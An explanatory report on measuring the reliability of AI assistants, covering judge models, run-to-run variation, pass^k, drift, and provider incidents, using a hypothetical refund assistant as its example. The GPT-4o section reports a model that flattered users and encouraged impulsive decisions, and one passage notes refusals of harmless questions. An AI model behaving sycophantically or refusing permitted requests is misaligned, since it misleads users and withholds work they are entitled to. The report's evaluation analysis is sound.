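Judges do better when experts have written down what a good answer contains. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), detailed marking criteria raised the correlation between a judge's scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62, though the judge's scores were still too high. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks, such as extracting facts from records, and 0.64 to 0.79 on summaries and reports. So the retailer should ask its judge "Did the reply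 tell the customer how to return the kettle?" rather than "Is the reply complete?"

Long tasks are also difficult to judge, because the judge must work out from a record of many steps whether the agent succeeded. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), the best judge of long computer tasks averaged 80.9% accuracy across successful and failed runs. *AgentJudgeBench* covers 3,808 workflows in which agents call tools. On its hard cases, every judge, regardless of size, levelled off between 77% and 82% accuracy when it had no reference answer.

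### Are newer models better judges?

Newer models are much better at recognising correct answers. On JudgeBench, where the right verdict is largely a matter of fact, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o (2024), 0.61 for GPT-5.4 (2026) and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). They switched off extended reasoning in several newer models, including GPT-5.4, so the results may understate the progress. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with human graders on 90% to 93% of answers to knowledge questions, with a kappa between 0.82 and 0.88.

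Progress is less even on other tasks. GPT-5.4 was hardly better than GPT-4o at predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, with a kappa of 0.46 against 0.45, and it had a stronger position bias. Agreement may be limited partly because people often disagree with each other about which reply is better.

The judge's prompt can still affect its accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored between 98% and 100% with every prompt, but a long prompt cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 99.6% to 82.3%, mostly because it rejected good answers. A team that changes its judge's model or prompt therefore needs to measure the error rates again.

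### When the experts disagree

The correction assumes that each response has a true grade that experts can supply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses using the same guide. The reliability of their ratings was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most damage.

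More training with the guide would probably not have solved this. Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible approaches, differing on whether to put safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context first. Their average rating might be a compromise that none of them would defend.

Agreement among AI judges does not settle such questions either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges agreed with one another far more than three human graders did (0.41 against 0.09) when scoring how comprehensive some legal reasoning was. Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score. The judges may agree only because they share habits that people do not.

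The retailer has an easier problem than the psychiatrists, because it writes its own refund policy and can decide whether that policy covers rain damage. Until it decides, it should report the disputed cases separately. If its experts disagree on 25 of the 500 cases, the pass rate can change by up to five percentage points depending on whose judgment is used.

### Standards that change during grading

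People also disagree with their own earlier grades. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The model's task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked out those criteria by grading, which the researchers called criteria drift.

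Some participants added criteria when they met a kind of bad output they hadn't expected. Others reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to pass outputs if most of the entities were proper nouns. One gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that a longer session would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on the outputs people saw. A new model can make mistakes that nobody thought to put in the guide. *RubricCraft* (2026) builds on this idea by deriving criteria from the points on which solutions differ.

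A marking guide that never changes keeps scores comparable, but the team may end up grading against a standard it no longer believes in. If the retailer tightens its guide and 15 passes become failures, the score drops by three points even though the assistant is the same. The team can separate the effect of a new guide from that of a new version of the assistant by saving every reply and regrading the old version's replies under the new guide. Experts also have to regrade the calibration sample, because a reply that was good under the old guide may be bad under the new one, which changes the judge's error rates.

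## Will a system that passes once pass again?

The retailer ran its refund assistant once on each of its 500 cases. If the team ran them again with the same model, instructions and tools, some results would probably change. A case that passed might fail, and one of the 25 failures might pass. Consistency means giving the same result on the same task under the same conditions, and running each case once can't measure it.

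### Why the same request gets different replies

Most of the variation comes from sampling, the random draw of each token, so an assistant that would approve a customer's refund nine times in ten can still refuse it. Developers can remove the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, notes that some reasoning models don't accept that setting. Replies from models that do accept it still vary a little.

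The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model performs a very large number of additions for each token.

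The assistant's reply to one customer can depend on how many other people are using the provider's server at that moment. The server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how it divides up the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that this is the main reason replies vary. Many engineers had blamed the chips, whose parallel processors can finish their work in an unpredictable order, but repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same answer every time.

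At temperature zero, a tiny rounding difference affects which token is chosen only when two tokens are almost equally probable. But each later token depends on the earlier ones, so one different token can change the rest of the reply. When Thinking Machines sent one request 1,000 times at temperature zero, it received 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical when it used code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a speed test, that code took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the usual code. A company that rents a model from a provider usually can't choose which code the provider runs.

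Rounding also affects replies at higher temperatures, by slightly changing the probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect is tiny for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. So borderline refund decisions are the most likely to change between runs. Runs can also diverge at more points in a long reply. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9% with the batch size and the number and type of chips, even though the software always took the most probable token.

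A steady overall success rate can hide these changes. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same 43 software requirements, and the model's success rate was close to 96% each time. But for ten of the requirements, the number of valid test cases GPT-5 produced changed between runs.

### Passing once and passing every time

Evaluators use two measures for repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. For a task on which each independent attempt succeeds with probability p,

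pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A programmer who can generate eight solutions and keep one that works may care about pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. When a system handles refunds, every attempt reaches a customer, so pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is usually more relevant. Both scores are averaged over the tasks in a test set.

Two systems can both score 90% in different ways. One passes the same nine tasks in ten on every attempt and always fails the tenth, while the other passes each task on nine attempts in ten.

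| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight tries (pass@8) | 90% | almost 100% |
| Eight successes in eight tries (pass^8) | 90% | 43% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

Outcome consistency, a measure from Rabanser and colleagues, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the system's pass rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the system always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the system passes it half the time.

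If each request arrives once, both systems fail 10,000 in 100,000, so the 43% doesn't mean that System B fails more customers. To reduce System A's failures, the retailer can find the kind of request that always fails and send it to a person. To reduce System B's, it can run each decision three times before paying and follow the majority, which would be right 97.2% of the time. The same majority vote would leave System A at 90%.

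With System B, two customers with identical broken kettles may also get different answers, which is hard to defend to either. A customer who is refused can try again. If the assistant wrongly approves a particular claim one time in ten, someone who submits it eight times has a 57% chance of getting the money at least once. The harness should therefore record refusals and stop the assistant from deciding the same claim again.

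The retailer can find out which system its assistant resembles by running the 500 cases a second time. About 48 results would change between the two runs if every case had a 5% chance of failing, and none would change if the same cases always failed. If a share d of the results changes, 1 − 2d estimates outcome consistency correctly on average, so 20 changes in 500 would give an estimate of 0.92.

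Estimating pass^k takes more runs. If a task succeeds in five of six runs, only five of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Raising five sixths to the fourth power would give 48%, but that method tends to overestimate pass^4.

### Easy questions, repeated and reworded

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested whether 18 recent models could answer easy questions correctly every time. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three close variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The researchers ran every question six times on each model. Their strictest measure, family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers all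 four questions in a family correctly in four runs each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | One try | Four out of four on one question | 16 out of 16 on a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

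The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strictest measure. The test includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail on everyday questions. They also don't show that people would do better. Individual people without calculators or other tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and nobody tested whether they could get 16 out of 16.

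On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and about half from questions it got right in some runs and wrong in others. GPT-6.2 Astra had very few questions with mixed results. It answered 97.5% of questions correctly four times out of four, compared with the 91.5% expected if each attempt had an independent 97.8% chance of success. It therefore behaves much more like System A than System B.

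Different companies' models often failed the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, which drew 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three questions drew 11 wrong answers in total. If the retailer used a second company's model to check the first, the check would catch few errors on a question like that one.

Errors in reading pictures made up 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, letting it work through more steps before answering, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. If the refund assistant judges photographs of damaged kettles, the retailer should test that ability separately and repeat the tests.

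### How errors add up over a long task

*Humanity's First Exam* asks for one answer at a time, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps. If each step succeeds with probability s, steps fail independently, and any failed step ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is

sⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 90% of ten-step tasks, 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 95% of 20-step tasks, the agent would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time.

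Kelly and colleagues partly test the independence assumption. If failures on the four questions in a family were independent, the strictest score would be about the fourth power of the score for four correct runs on one question. For Gemini 4 Carbon that would be 77.4%, and the actual score was 80.5%. Across the 12 best models, the actual scores were 1.9 to 7.8 points above this baseline. So a failure on one question made a failure on a similar one only slightly more likely. But the models answered these questions in separate conversations. In a long task, each step builds on earlier ones, so one error can affect everything after it.

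The formula can be too pessimistic, partly because agents sometimes recover from their errors. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 and earlier on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated retailer of computer parts. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database listed as "VortexLabs". Three models found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found nothing at first, but it tried other searches. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps would complete about 37% of 100-step tasks if it repaired none of its errors, and about 61% if it repaired half of them.

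Uneven difficulty also raises the completion rate. Suppose the agent gets every step right in half of its tasks and 98% of steps right in the other half. Its average is still 99% per step, but it will complete about 57% of its 100-step tasks, because the errors are concentrated in fewer tasks.

Errors can also make later errors more likely, in which case the formula overestimates how often the whole task succeeds. If the assistant reads the wrong order number at the third step, it may then check the wrong price, apply the wrong deadline and refund the wrong customer. Rabanser and colleagues note that Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023, after the chatbot became unstable in long ones. They list how quickly errors build up over long sessions as an open research question. Until that is known, a team is better off measuring how often its agent completes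 whole tasks of realistic length than multiplying the success rates of single steps.

Many failures on long tasks come from weakness in a particular ability rather than from small errors adding up. In another of the simulated retailer's tasks, GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It retrieved the right tickets, including one from a parent whose son had bought something without permission. The parent wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived, which made the request a return, but GPT-5 left the ticket out. The best model in that study failed about 40% of the tasks, and Ritchie and colleagues found that failures clustered around particular abilities instead of occurring at random.

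A newer test had a similar result. Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, reports in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* that GPT-5.5 solved 52% of routine business tasks in all five runs, and only about 60% on the most generous scoring. The two scores are close, which leaves little room for failures due to chance. The model probably failed most of the remaining tasks in every run.

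### Measuring an agent's reliability in twelve ways

Rabanser and colleagues studied whether agents had become more reliable as they became more accurate. They divided reliability into four dimensions and defined twelve measures, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same actions in the same order, and cost about the same |
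| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when instructions are reworded, tools fail or data formats change |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm could follow |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. The airline part of τ-bench has 26 tasks, not counting the faulty ones, which were excluded. Each agent attempted every task five times.

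The team then had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, with the typing errors, abbreviations and unfinished sentences that real users produce. The test software injected faults, such as timeouts, into tool calls with a probability of 20%. In other runs, it renamed data fields and changed the format of dates and times. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules, such as a failure to verify the customer's identity.

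Accuracy rose steadily over the two years that the models span, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible ones on GAIA. Overall reliability here is an average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

Calibration and compliance with rules both clearly improved. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success. Recent Claude models were especially well calibrated. The newest models also committed far fewer rule violations, but the most common violation on the airline tasks was still a wrong charge or refund, the one the retailer would worry about most.

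Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, improved much less. An agent that gives every refund decision 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time has perfect calibration, but its confidence scores don't help staff choose which decisions to check. On GAIA, discrimination did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models. It generally improved on the airline tasks, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence scores that were even modestly useful for identifying failures.

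Consistency barely improved either. Agents tended to take similar actions in each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An earlier version of the study understated outcome consistency because its formula gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. The final version, published at the ICML conference in 2026, uses the (2p − 1)² formula instead.

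On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the corrected scores for outcome consistency range from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, a score of 0.87 means two runs of the same task disagree about 8% of the time, and 0.55 means about 28%. The least accurate agent, which succeeded on only 16.7% of tasks, scored 0.80, higher than ten of the others, mainly because it kept failing. A buyer therefore needs to read consistency together with accuracy.

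Most agents coped well with faults and changed formats, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. The result for faults is weaker than it looks because, according to the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so an agent would encounter an error on only about 2% of its calls instead of 20%.

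The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks are a very small sample. The researchers ran each benchmark with a single harness, and another might have given different results. The safety scores depend on a model judge. Estimating outcome consistency from only five runs also makes it look slightly too high. For a task that passes nine times in ten, the expected score is 0.71, but the true value is 0.64.

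The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which may overstate consistency in ordinary use. But they left reasoning models, including several of the newer models, on their default settings. Some of the apparent lack of progress on consistency may therefore come from comparing older models at temperature zero with newer ones that were still sampling.

The dashboard has not kept up with new releases. In late November 2026 it still listed the same 15 models, the newest from May. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable. Results also depend heavily on the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its overall consistency as 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, so a retailer can't assume that either score would carry over to refunds.

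### Does a capable enough model need separate reliability tests?

Making models more accurate does not yet remove the need to measure reliability separately, because two models with the same accuracy below 100% can fail in very different ways, as Systems A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that separate measures would be redundant for a model with 100% accuracy, since it would also be perfectly consistent and rewording the question would never throw it off. But they note that current models are far from 100% on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

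*Humanity's First Exam* tested newer models, and some of its results support the objection. The 18 models rank in almost the same order by their score on a single try as by the strictest measure, with only two neighbouring pairs changing places. The most accurate model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also the most consistent. The share of questions it answered correctly at least once in four tries was only 0.4 percentage points higher than the share it answered correctly every time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the least accurate model, the difference was 31 points. Someone who only wanted to pick the most reliable model on this test could have used accuracy alone.

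Accuracy is a weaker guide to whether a model fails a question every time or only sometimes. With reasoning effort set to low, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored about 91% on a single try. Over four tries, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 95.6% of questions correctly at least once and 84.4% every time, compared with 93.7% and 87.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. Running each model several times and using its most common answer would therefore probably correct more of Gemini 4 Carbon's mistakes than Claude Fable 5.2's, although chance may explain part of the difference between them.

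Kelly and colleagues also stress how much small differences in accuracy can grow under stricter measures. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 points below GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points below it on the strictest measure. Refusals to answer harmless questions account for about four of those 29 points. Much of the rest follows mathematically from the single-try failure rates, which were 8.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A buyer could have anticipated this by comparing those rates, which differ fourfold, instead of the success rates.

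Separate measures are most justified for predictability and safety, which *Humanity's First Exam* does not cover. On GAIA, more accurate systems were not reliably better at signalling when they were likely to be wrong, and a pass rate does not measure how serious the remaining failures are. If the retailer plans to have staff check only the refunds on which the assistant reports low confidence, it should first compare the confidence scores of its 25 failed cases with those of the 475 that passed. If the scores are similar, staff would do just as well to check a random sample of refunds.

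## How long does a test result stay valid?

The refund assistant scored 95% with one model, one set of instructions and one harness, using the documents and records it could search at the time. The test requests came from the kinds of customer who had written in before. If any of these changes, the new combination is untested. The score may stay the same, but the old result can't show that. A test result therefore has no fixed lifetime. It may hold for a year, or it may be out of date within a day because somebody edited one sentence of the instructions.

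| Part | What can change it | Can the retailer see the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider updates it, withdraws it or runs it on different software | Only partly |
| Instructions | Staff edit them after a complaint | Yes |
| Harness | A developer changes a tool or a default setting, or a supplier updates its agent software | Yes for its own code, not always for a supplier's |
| Data | Somebody rewrites the returns policy or adds new products | Yes, if that person tells the testers |
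| Users | A sale brings in new customers, or people learn which wording gets a refund | Only afterwards, from live requests |

A company can miss a drop in quality even when it made the change itself and has a large testing team. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of how this happened to them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The name stayed the same, but a company that had tested ChatGPT for its staff in March was using a different product by the end of April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

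OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. In training, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and makes high-scoring responses more likely. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

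The offline evaluations generally looked good, and an A/B test suggested that the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

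A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI's test measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped make the model too agreeable. People often like replies that agree with them, so testing with more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday could clearly see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and now lets behavioural problems block a release even when nobody can measure them precisely.

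The expert testers were right this time, but OpenAI does not report how often testers feel uneasy about a version that turns out to be fine. If that happens often, a rule that any tester's doubts can stop a release would also block many good updates. A less drastic response is to test the doubt. When a tester says the replies feel off, the team can ask what is off and write fifty cases to check it.

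### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

| Start | What Anthropic changed | What went wrong | End |
|---|---|---|---|
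| 4 March | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | The agent seemed less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Cleared old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | The agent became forgetful and repeated itself | 10 April |
| 16 April | Added an instruction to write less | The quality of its code fell | 20 April |

Anthropic's tests of the first change had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster than high effort on most tasks. Anthropic made medium effort the default because high effort sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. Users preferred the more capable setting, but most kept the default even though they could have switched back. The tests had measured the drop in capability correctly, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter to users.

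The second change contained a bug. The harness normally keeps the agent's earlier reasoning so the model can use it at later steps. Anthropic meant to delete this reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the harness deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

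The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's staff, who use the product every day. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, a condition few tests include. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, one of them by hiding it in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause after the complaints came in.

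The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks and found no drop in performance in the evaluations it ran. Later, engineers removed the lines of the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

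A 3% drop on one of many evaluations is not strong evidence by itself. A team that runs 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when nothing has changed. This drop is more convincing because it appeared with two models and users had already complained. Withdrawing one line also had little downside, so Anthropic did not need to be certain.

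The complaints were also hard to interpret. The changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like an inconsistent decline, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, software that other companies use to build agents, so a company that had built its harness on it could have received worse results without changing anything. Companies that called the models directly through Anthropic's API (the interface through which other software sends requests to a model) were not affected.

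### Faults on the provider's servers

Calling a model directly does not always avoid such problems. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three faults in the software and servers that run its models made some replies worse in August and September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the servers shared their work later raised this to 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. The third came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for chips, and sometimes made the system discard the most probable token.

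Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The low rate of misrouted requests must have made the problems even harder to detect. At 0.8%, only about four of the retailer's 500 test cases would go to the wrong servers, and if all four failed as a result, the score would drop by less than one point. Some customers would get much worse results than the average, because a customer whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to have later messages sent there too.

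The misrouting rate also depended on where a company bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two companies using the same model and instructions could get different results because they had different suppliers.

In one of these incidents, an upgrade to the serving software made some replies from Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours, according to an Anthropic status report quoted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025). Anthropic has said it does not change a model's weights after release without changing the version number. It kept to that here, but customers still received worse replies under the same version number.

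### How much does behaviour drift?

Drift is a change over time in how a model responds to the same requests. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

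The programming result came from a change in format. The June release put extra marks around its code. Chat programs use these marks to display code neatly, but they make the code fail if a computer runs the whole reply. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, June's pass rate was 70%, against 52% for March. The June release wrote better programs, but it would have broken any product that ran its replies directly.

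*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a 2023 critique, pointed out that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. The critique also tested 500 composite numbers and found that March's GPT-4 called almost every number prime, while June's called almost every number composite. A test containing only primes therefore gives the March model a high score and the June model a low one. The critique concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost ability.

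The drop from 84% to 51% comes from the revised version of the study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. The March release recognised about 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites. The June release still called nearly everything composite, so its 51% was no better than guessing. The composites in the critique were harder, with no factor below 30, which may explain why the March release did so much worse on them. The critique's point about behaviour still seems right, because the June release had mostly stopped working through the problem before answering, even when asked to.

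The difference between behaviour and ability may not matter much to somebody running an application, because, as the critique itself acknowledges, a product built around the old behaviour can stop working either way. The distinction still helps in choosing a fix, since a change of format may need only a few lines of code, whereas a lost ability may need another model.

Individual answers can also change more than the average score does. On a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to about 82%, but 12.2% of its answers differed between the two releases. Some answers would differ even without a new release, because models vary between runs. On a set of opinion questions, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between the March and June releases, compared with 3% between two runs of the March release and 7% between two runs of the June release.

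Without such a baseline, testers can easily mistake chance variation for drift. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, gave 25 prompts to seven Claude models through Anthropic's website, three to five times each. The prompts covered login code, data validation, and output in fixed formats such as JSON, which other programs can read. Code for logins and databases was stable across models, but the format of the structured output often changed. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one program in JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information.

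One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test, then failed a security check the next day. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have changed something on its servers. Variation between runs could also explain the failure, since identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another. The researchers could not fix the exact version or settings on the website. Their study, which they describe as exploratory, is better evidence that formats differ between models than that Sonnet 4 changed overnight.

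### When better instructions make things worse

Most changes to an application come from its own team. For example, someone notices that the assistant is too wordy, or that it doesn't cite the policy, and adds a sentence to its instructions. If the change makes the application worse at something else, testers call this a regression.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* tested such additions on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It used 30 cases for each of three tasks: extracting data in a strict format, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions, such as those about length. The table shows how many cases passed with the original instructions, with general rules added to the user's prompt, and with a fuller set of system instructions.

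| Model and task | Original | General rules added | Fuller instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Llama 3, cited answers | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Llama 3, following instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5, cited answers | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5, following instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |

With the general rules, Qwen 2.5's correct cited answers fell from 26 to 9, while Llama 3's rose from 19 to 22. Instructions that help one model can therefore harm another. Combining the tasks would have hidden this, because Qwen 2.5's total barely changed under the general rules, from 50 passes out of 90 to 48. Under the fuller instructions, its total rose to 65 even though its score on cited answers fell by ten.

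The new instructions caused harm even when they did not contradict the old ones. In another version, the added guidance included an explicit instruction to keep to the required formats and sources, and cited answers still fell to 21 for Qwen 2.5 and 16 for Llama 3.

With 30 cases per task, chance could explain the smaller differences, such as 19 against 16, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 26 to 9. The cited-answer checks tested only for citation marks and expected words, so a false answer could pass. Both models are far smaller than those most companies use, and a few added rules may affect larger ones less. Still, Anthropic's instruction to write less made much larger models worse at coding, so size alone does not remove the risk.

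### Replacing the model

Many companies build their software so that an engineer can change the model by editing one line. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of all respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system during the past year while keeping the rest of the application.

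Among those 47%, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond changing the model, and 36% said more than a month. Only 13% described it as almost effortless. The new model did at least as well as the old one for 55%. The other 45% either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model.

The 45% combines two different outcomes, and the survey did not cover which parts of the application people had to rework. The figure also may not count companies that tried a new model in private, saw that it did worse and never released it. Weeks of work don't always mean that something went wrong, because a careful team would spend some of that time testing.

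Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-management software company Box, says the drops occur because engineers adapt their software to the behavior of the model they started with, and a new model behaves differently. He expects the harness to make more difference than the choice between today's best models, and Box now tests models and harnesses together. A new model's higher benchmark score is little help, because the benchmark used a different harness.

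PayPal found a related problem with fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a company's own examples. The extra training does not carry over when the model changes, so the company has to repeat it. Partly for this reason, PayPal has decided to fine-tune less.

Some companies now use a router, which chooses a model for each request. The retailer's router might send simple questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive one. A test result for such a system depends on the router's choices as well as on the models. If the router starts to send damage claims to the cheap model, the overall score can fall even though no model has changed. Varun Talwar, a co-founder of Tetrate, which sells a router, says customers start with one team and extend automatic routing only if the answers are as good as before and cost less.

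### Pinned versions expire

A pinned version is a fixed, dated release of a model. An application can keep using it until its owner chooses another or the provider withdraws it. Pinning prevents most surprise changes to the model and lets a team test a replacement before customers use it. A business rarely has a good reason not to pin the model in an application that matters to it.

The protection is temporary because providers withdraw old models, and requests to a withdrawn model fail. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and perhaps only two weeks for previews. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

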